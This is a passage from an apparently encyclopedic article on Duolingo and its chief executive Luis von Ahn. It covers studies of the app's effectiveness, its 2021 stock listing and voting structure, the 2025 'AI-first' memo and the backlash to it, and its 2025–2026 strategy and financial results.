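In *Mobile-assisted language learning* (2019), Loewen, Crowther and colleagues examined their own use of Duolingo, in a study designed without funding from the company. Eight graduate students and a professor, none of whom knew any Turkish, learned the language on the app for a class project. They improved, and those who spent more time tended to improve more. Only two reached 34 hours within the planned 12 weeks. Five others got there later, and two stopped. The participants liked the game features and the flexibility, but their motivation varied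 and some of the material frustrated them. All nine were language researchers, so they were not typical users, though one might have expected them to persist more easily than most.

Loewen and colleagues also describe an experiment with schoolchildren who learned Spanish for 40 minutes a week, either from a teacher or on Duolingo. After 12 weeks, the two groups' grammar and vocabulary scores did not differ significantly. The experiment compared Duolingo with teaching more directly than the 2012 study did, but it covered only about eight hours of learning and did not test conversation.

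Most of the larger recent studies come at least partly from Duolingo's own staff:

- Duolingo announced that people who had completed five units of Spanish or French did as well in reading and listening as students after four university semesters, in less than half the time. The first author works for the company. Its prospectus turned this into a claim that they "learn as much", although the comparison did not cover speaking or writing.
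- Smith, Jiang and Peters, in *The effectiveness of Duolingo in developing receptive and productive language knowledge*, followed 48 people learning Spanish on their own for three months. After about 27 hours they had improved significantly on every measure, including speaking and writing. Two of the three authors work for Duolingo.
- Jiang, Peters and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of Duolingo English Courses in Developing Reading and Listening Proficiency*, tested 245 people who had completed the basic part of an English course. Three of the four authors work for Duolingo.

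The first and third of these looked only at people who had finished a large part of a course, so they leave out everyone who gave up. There is fairly good evidence that people who keep using Duolingo learn vocabulary and other language skills. The evidence that the app can replace a class is much weaker. Von Ahn said in 2016 that Duolingo worked better as a supplement to formal teaching, but by 2026 he was calling it about as effective as a classroom.

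### Engagement against learning

Critics worry that features designed to bring people back displace features that would teach them more. The linguist Stephen Krashen argued in 2014 that Duolingo mostly develops conscious knowledge about a language, whereas people become competent through subconscious learning. Loewen and colleagues found that the exercises lacked context and communicative tasks. Von Ahn accepts that Duolingo long had no good way to practise conversation. The company tried pairing learners with each other, but only about 5% of them, whom he calls extreme extroverts, used the feature.

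A streak can also encourage users to do only the minimum. At the event that McDowell recorded, an audience member with a 2,602-day streak told von Ahn that the streak worked for her, but that she stopped each day once she had extended it. She wanted something to push her to do more than one quick lesson. He replied that the company knew its rewards were not good enough and had been frustrated about them for ten years.

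Asked on Masters of Scale whether engagement and learning ever conflict, von Ahn said that they mostly go together. He conceded that Duolingo cannot frustrate people as much as a classroom can, so "we probably are teaching a little less", but he thinks the extra time people spend on it more than makes up for this.

This is plausible, since someone who learns half as much per hour but studies three times as long learns more overall. But none of the studies above tests it. Researchers would have to assign people at random to a more demanding course or a more entertaining one, then test all of them months later, including those who had quit. Duolingo is unusually well placed to do this because it already runs hundreds of randomised tests every quarter. Its prospectus described those tests mainly as a way to improve engagement, although it also mentioned learning and subscriptions.

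### The stock market listing

Duolingo went public on the Nasdaq on 28 July 2021. It had expected to sell its shares for $85 to $95 each, but investor demand pushed the price to $102, according to *This language-learning company soared in its Nasdaq debut* (Estrada, 2021). The offering raised $520.8 million. About $352 million went to the company after costs, and most of the rest went to existing shareholders who were selling. Hacker sold 50,000 shares in the offering, and von Ahn sold none.

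At $102 a share, the 35.9 million shares outstanding were worth about $3.66 billion, up from a valuation of $1.5 billion in December 2019. The shares opened at $141 and closed the first day at $139.01. Estrada gives a valuation of $6.5 billion, which equals the opening price times about 46 million shares, a total that includes stock options and awards that staff had not yet turned into shares.

The company was growing quickly but still losing money:

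| | 2019 | 2020 | First quarter of 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $70.8 million | $161.7 million | $55.4 million |
| Net loss | $13.6 million | $15.8 million | $13.5 million |
| Daily active users | 5.2 million | 8.2 million | 9.5 million |
| Paying subscribers | 0.9 million | 1.6 million | 1.8 million |

Duolingo lost almost as much in the first three months of 2021 as in all of 2020. Revenue had nearly doubled from a year earlier, but spending on research and development had more than doubled, and spending on sales and marketing had more than tripled.

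In a blog post that week, von Ahn wrote that he had always told investors that Duolingo was "a mission-driven organization, and that will never change". The share structure made it harder for new investors to change the mission. The public bought Class A shares, with one vote each, while the founders and early investors held Class B shares, with 20 votes each. Class B shares carried 97.8% of the votes after the listing.

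This did not give the founders a majority at first. Von Ahn had 15.3% of the votes and Hacker 15.2%, and one investment fund, NewView Capital, had more than either. But when an owner sells a Class B share, it generally becomes a Class A share and loses its extra votes. As the early investors' Class B shares converted, the founders' share of the vote grew. Duolingo's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists von Ahn with 40.0% of the votes and Hacker with 35.8%, so by April 2026 the two together could outvote all the other shareholders.

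## Chief executive of a public company and the use of AI, 2021–2026

Despite the founders' voting control, von Ahn has to persuade people to accept his decisions. He told Masters of Scale in spring 2026 that his job hardly changed in the first couple of years after the listing, but did when he wanted a new strategy, because he had to convince the board, the staff and the investors, most of whom he never speaks to.

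In the short term, Duolingo's users, investors and employees want different things. In what von Ahn admits is a caricature, users want the best possible lessons for free, investors want the company to charge every user as much as it can, and employees want to give the product away and also make a lot of money. He believes their interests align in the long term, because the company that puts its users' education first will end up the largest, but he concedes he cannot prove it.

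Von Ahn was still chief executive in November 2026, when he presented the company's third-quarter results. He also sits on the board of Figma, which makes design software. His charity, the Luis von Ahn Foundation, supports projects in Guatemala.

### The AI-first memo

Braun (2025) reports in *Duolingo's CEO outlined his plan to become an 'AI-first' company* that on 28 April 2025 von Ahn emailed all of Duolingo's staff about AI and then posted the email on LinkedIn. Although he published it himself, heise online's *AI thirst rather than AI first* describes the email as a leak.

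He compared AI to the mobile phone, on which Duolingo had bet early. Most of his argument was about course material. Writing it by hand was slow, and the company had recently switched to a process that used AI. Without AI, he wrote, it would take decades to produce enough material for more learners. He then set out five rules, which Willison (2025) reproduces:

- Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle.
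- It would look at how applicants used AI when hiring.
- Performance reviews would take employees' use of AI into account.
- A team could add staff only if it could not automate more of its work.
- Most departments would start projects to change fundamentally how they worked.

BusinessGhana's *Duolingo will replace contract workers with AI* includes a longer extract, in which von Ahn wrote that he would rather move fast and take "occasional small hits on quality" than wait for the technology to be perfect. He also wrote that he did not mean to replace "Duos", as the company calls its employees, but to remove bottlenecks so that they could do more.

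The post drew hundreds of comments. According to Quartz, many came from users worried about the company's employees and about their own 1,000-day streaks. Ivanova (2025), in *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments*, reports that commenters also attacked AI under every recent post on Duolingo's TikTok and Instagram accounts. Under a video in which a toy baby owl asked its mother for a cookie, the most popular comment was a request for "real people running the company". Ivanova also quotes von Ahn's prediction on the No Priors podcast that AI would soon teach any subject better than human teachers. He said schools would continue to exist "because you still need childcare".

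On 22 May he posted a clarification on LinkedIn, saying that he did not see AI as replacing what employees did and that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before. He promised staff workshops, advisory councils and time to experiment. In the passages Ivanova quotes, he withdrew none of the five rules, and the memo had already told employees that AI would not replace them, though she calls the post a complete reversal. He did change his position on quality. Less than four weeks after accepting small losses in quality, he promised work "at the same or better level of quality".

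In August 2025, von Ahn took the blame for the controversy over his AI memo, telling the New York Times, "This was on me. I did not give enough context" (Coacci, 2025, *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo 'did not give enough context'*). He said the memo had caused no controversy inside Duolingo, and that outsiders had assumed a listed company must be after profit or trying to lay people off.

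By spring 2026 he thought the rule that counted AI use in employees' reviews had been a mistake. He told Masters of Scale that many employees had come to him to say they were using AI for its own sake because their reviews would count it. He decided that reviews should measure how much someone contributes to the company, with or without AI, and Duolingo removed AI use from them. This changed the policy, whereas in 2025 he had mostly changed how he explained it. The change also suggests that staff had been less comfortable with the memo than he said, at least once they had to work under it.

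### Layoffs and contractors

Von Ahn said in August 2025 that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee and did not plan to. In 2026 he repeated that it had never had a layoff, and said its workforce had grown in the year of the memo. No report on the memo contradicts him. The workforce was about 10% larger in autumn 2026 than a year earlier. Growth is consistent with his claim but does not prove it, because a company can dismiss some people while hiring more.

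His statement does not cover contractors, the subject of the memo's first rule. Duolingo had cut the number of freelancers before the memo, citing generative AI, according to heise online. In August 2025, von Ahn suggested that AI had reduced the number of contractors, Quartz reports.

He also told the New York Times that Duolingo had always used contractors for temporary tasks and that their number had "gone up and down depending on needs". In the memo, however, he announced that one kind of work would move from contractors to AI and gave no reason to expect it to move back.

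Von Ahn is probably right about full-time employees, but people did lose work at Duolingo because of AI. Some readers mistook the memo for a plan to fire employees. Others objected that Duolingo was replacing people with software, which is what the first rule meant.

### What AI did for the staff's work

In August 2025 von Ahn expected AI to change jobs within five years, mainly by letting one person accomplish more, "rather than having fewer people". Duolingo had begun setting aside time on Fridays, which he called "F-r-A-I-days", for teams to experiment with AI.

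In 2026 he went further, saying he wanted to hire more people because each could now do more. This makes sense for a company with a long list of things to build, since a more productive employee is worth more to it. A company with a fixed amount of work would need fewer people. The memo's rule on new staff seems closer to the second case, because it required teams to automate work before asking for more people.

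Von Ahn also described what he calls the golden rule of AI at Duolingo, which is that staff must use it to benefit learners. It may save money, but he does not want that to be the main purpose, partly because employees would not find a plan to save $10 million very motivating.

He had become more sceptical about what AI could do. He told Masters of Scale that one of its biggest problems is that "it demos really well". Someone who sees AI write one good story will be impressed, but Duolingo may need 1,000 stories for a course, and he said that about 20% of them might be "pure slop". Someone would then have to read all 1,000 to find the roughly 200 bad ones. He also said that AI did not come close to the creativity or polish of Duolingo's best artists and designers.

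AI's effect on programming had also disappointed him. Duolingo's engineers were all using AI, but for a long time the number of features they released each month did not increase. AI sometimes did something amazing, but at other times its code failed, and engineers spent about as long working out why as they had saved elsewhere. He thought coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision, were improving matters slightly. One engineer on one project might work ten times faster, but von Ahn had not seen anything like that across the company.

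A figure from November 2026 suggests that this had changed. *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Duolingo had run about 90% more experiments in the most recent month than a year earlier, with about 10% more employees. That is roughly 70% more experiments per employee. The company now runs hundreds of A/B tests a week, compared with about 40 when it went public.

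This figure is better evidence than an anecdote about one fast engineer, and it measures something close to the output that von Ahn had said was flat. It does not show how much of the increase came from AI. Duolingo had decided to put more effort into user growth, which it pursues mainly through A/B tests, so staff may have run more tests because managers wanted more. The figure also covers only one month, and a test can be as small as a new colour for a button. To assess AI's contribution, it would help to know how many tests led to lasting improvements and how much staff time each took.

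### Conversation practice with AI

AI has had a clearer effect on the product. Few learners wanted to practise conversation with each other, but Duolingo's Video Call feature lets them practise with an AI.

The company at first offered Video Call only in Max, its most expensive subscription. When Javed asked in May 2026 why users had to pay to practise with AI, von Ahn said that it "also costs us money". A call originally cost Duolingo about $0.30, so a user who made one call a day would have cost it about $9 a month.

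By November the cost had fallen to well under $0.01 a call, or less than $0.30 a month for the same learner. Von Ahn credited the drop mainly to open-source or open-weight models, which a company can run without paying the developer for each use. Duolingo then began moving Video Call into Super, its cheaper subscription, where it can reach about ten times as many people. A/B tests had indicated that the move would also be good for revenue.

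Max then had little reason to exist. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Duolingo decided to stop selling it and to move individual Max subscribers to a Super family plan at the same price. Free users still did not get Video Call with this change. Calls cost less than a cent each, so cost is a weaker reason for excluding free users than it was in May, although small costs add up when most users do not pay.

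### Will people still learn languages?

Software can now translate speech as people talk. Von Ahn told Masters of Scale that he does not worry that this will remove the need for Duolingo, and he gave a different reason for each of its two main groups of users.

The first group learns languages as a hobby. Computers have played chess better than the world champion since the 1990s, and millions of people still learn chess. Von Ahn expects language hobbyists to care just as little about what a computer can do. The second group is learning English for a job or to study abroad, and he says they need to know the language themselves.

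The argument about hobbyists is persuasive, but the one about English depends on what employers and universities demand. A student can hardly join in a seminar through a translation app, but an employer who needs someone to answer emails from abroad may stop asking for English. About half of Duolingo's users are learning English, so if translation does reduce the value of English at work, the company would lose some of the people who had the strongest practical reason to use it.

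The number of people using Duolingo has kept rising, so AI translation has not yet caused an obvious collapse in demand. But the total includes people who use Duolingo to study mathematics, music and chess, and by November 2026 chess alone had 10 million daily users. Many of them may study a language too, but no one can tell from the company-wide total how fast language learning is growing.

Some people ask von Ahn why anyone should learn anything once AI can do it. He replies that a society in which nobody learned would be chaotic, and that people need mathematics, for example, to learn to think logically. He expects AI to change what people learn but does not know how. He worries more that people will spend their time scrolling through social media, or give up on life "because AI can do everything". He would like billions of people to be learning something meaningful within ten years, and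 considers Duolingo's 100 million or so users too few to declare success.

### User growth before revenue

This ambition is partly why von Ahn put user growth ahead of revenue. He thinks AI will let Duolingo teach much better over the next few years and change how most people learn, so he wants to win as many users as possible while that happens. A more immediate reason was that user growth had slowed towards the end of 2025, just when he thought it should be speeding up.

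Investors first felt the change in November 2025, when Duolingo reported strong third-quarter results but management said it was favouring long-term user growth and had limited its experiments with ways to make money, according to StockStory (2025). The shares fell by about 25% in a day, according to AllInvestView's *Duolingo Inc. Class A Common Stock Q3 2025 Earnings Recap* (2025). Von Ahn told Masters of Scale that he had known the stock market would react badly to lower revenue forecasts.

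The table compares the third quarters of three years. The figures come from Duolingo's *shareholder letter Q3 2025* (2025), 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of the company's 2026 filing, and StockStory's *Duolingo's (NASDAQ:DUOL) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 11.1%* (2026), which gives the latest margin.

| Third quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Daily active users | 37.2 million | 50.5 million | 64.9 million |
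| Growth in daily users | – | 36% | 29% |
| Revenue | $192.6 million | $271.7 million | $309 million |
| Growth in revenue | – | 41% | 13.7% |
| Operating profit as a share of revenue | 7% | 12.9% | 7.8% |

Duolingo's user growth rose from 23% in the second quarter of 2026 to 29% in the third. That was below the 36% of a year earlier, but the user base was larger, so the company added slightly more daily users (14.4 million against 13.3 million).

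Von Ahn attributes most of the growth to A/B tests that made people more likely to keep using the app. The second-quarter figures are consistent with this. Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* reports that daily users rose by 23% but monthly users by only 10%, to 140.6 million. Much of the increase in daily users therefore came from people using the app on more days. To reach billions of people, he needs to attract many more who have never used Duolingo, as well as keep existing learners.

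The company also let people revive streaks they had lost, and it formed partnerships with the mobile games Brawl Stars and Eggy Party, whose players could earn rewards by returning to Duolingo on several days. The partnerships involved no payments. Von Ahn also wanted the company to rely less on the owl's stunts in its marketing and to tell people more often that the app works.

Revenue growth fell from 41% to about 14% in a year. Bookings, which count what customers buy in a quarter even if the company records some of it as revenue later, grew by only 8% in the second quarter of 2026. Some slowdown was likely anyway, because user growth was already weakening when von Ahn changed course. But he had chosen to limit advertisements and other ways of pushing free users to subscribe, and had told investors to expect less revenue as a result.

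The fall in profit is less worrying than it looks. 24/7 Wall St. reported that operating income fell by 39%, to $24.2 million, but based on the margins in the table, it fell by about 31%, from roughly $35 million. In the same quarter, Duolingo set aside $11.4 million for a staff bonus that depends on user growth in the fourth quarter. Without that expense, operating income would have been about the same as a year earlier. The bonus also gives employees a financial interest in the new strategy.

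In November 2026 management began to focus more on making money again, with plans for longer free trials, in-app purchases and better advertisements. Von Ahn promised not to "add friction to the free user experience". The number of subscribers was still growing more slowly than the number of users, and the company said that people can take years to start paying. Shareholders have filed several class actions alleging that Duolingo misled them about trends in user growth.

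### The company's value

Duolingo was worth about $16.8 billion in August 2025, according to Coacci. StockStory put its value at $11.9 billion around the November results, and Masters of Scale put it at just over $4.5 billion by spring 2026. It had risen to $5.7 billion by July, according to Javed.

The Masters of Scale interviewer linked the AI-first memo to trouble with Duolingo's share price. The memo probably does not explain most of the decline, because the company was still worth $16.8 billion almost four months after von Ahn posted it. The 25% fall in November 2025 followed the change in strategy much more closely.

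Duolingo's shares rose after its third-quarter results of 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo (DUOL) Surges 7.8% After Q3 2026 Earnings Hit EDGAR* (2026) valued the company at roughly $7 billion on 4 November, with the shares at $174.12 during the day's trading. That price probably implies a value nearer $8 billion, since StockStory had valued the company at $6.33 billion the day before, when the shares were much cheaper. Either way, Duolingo had lost more than half its value since August 2025, but its shares were still above their first-day close of $139.01 in 2021.
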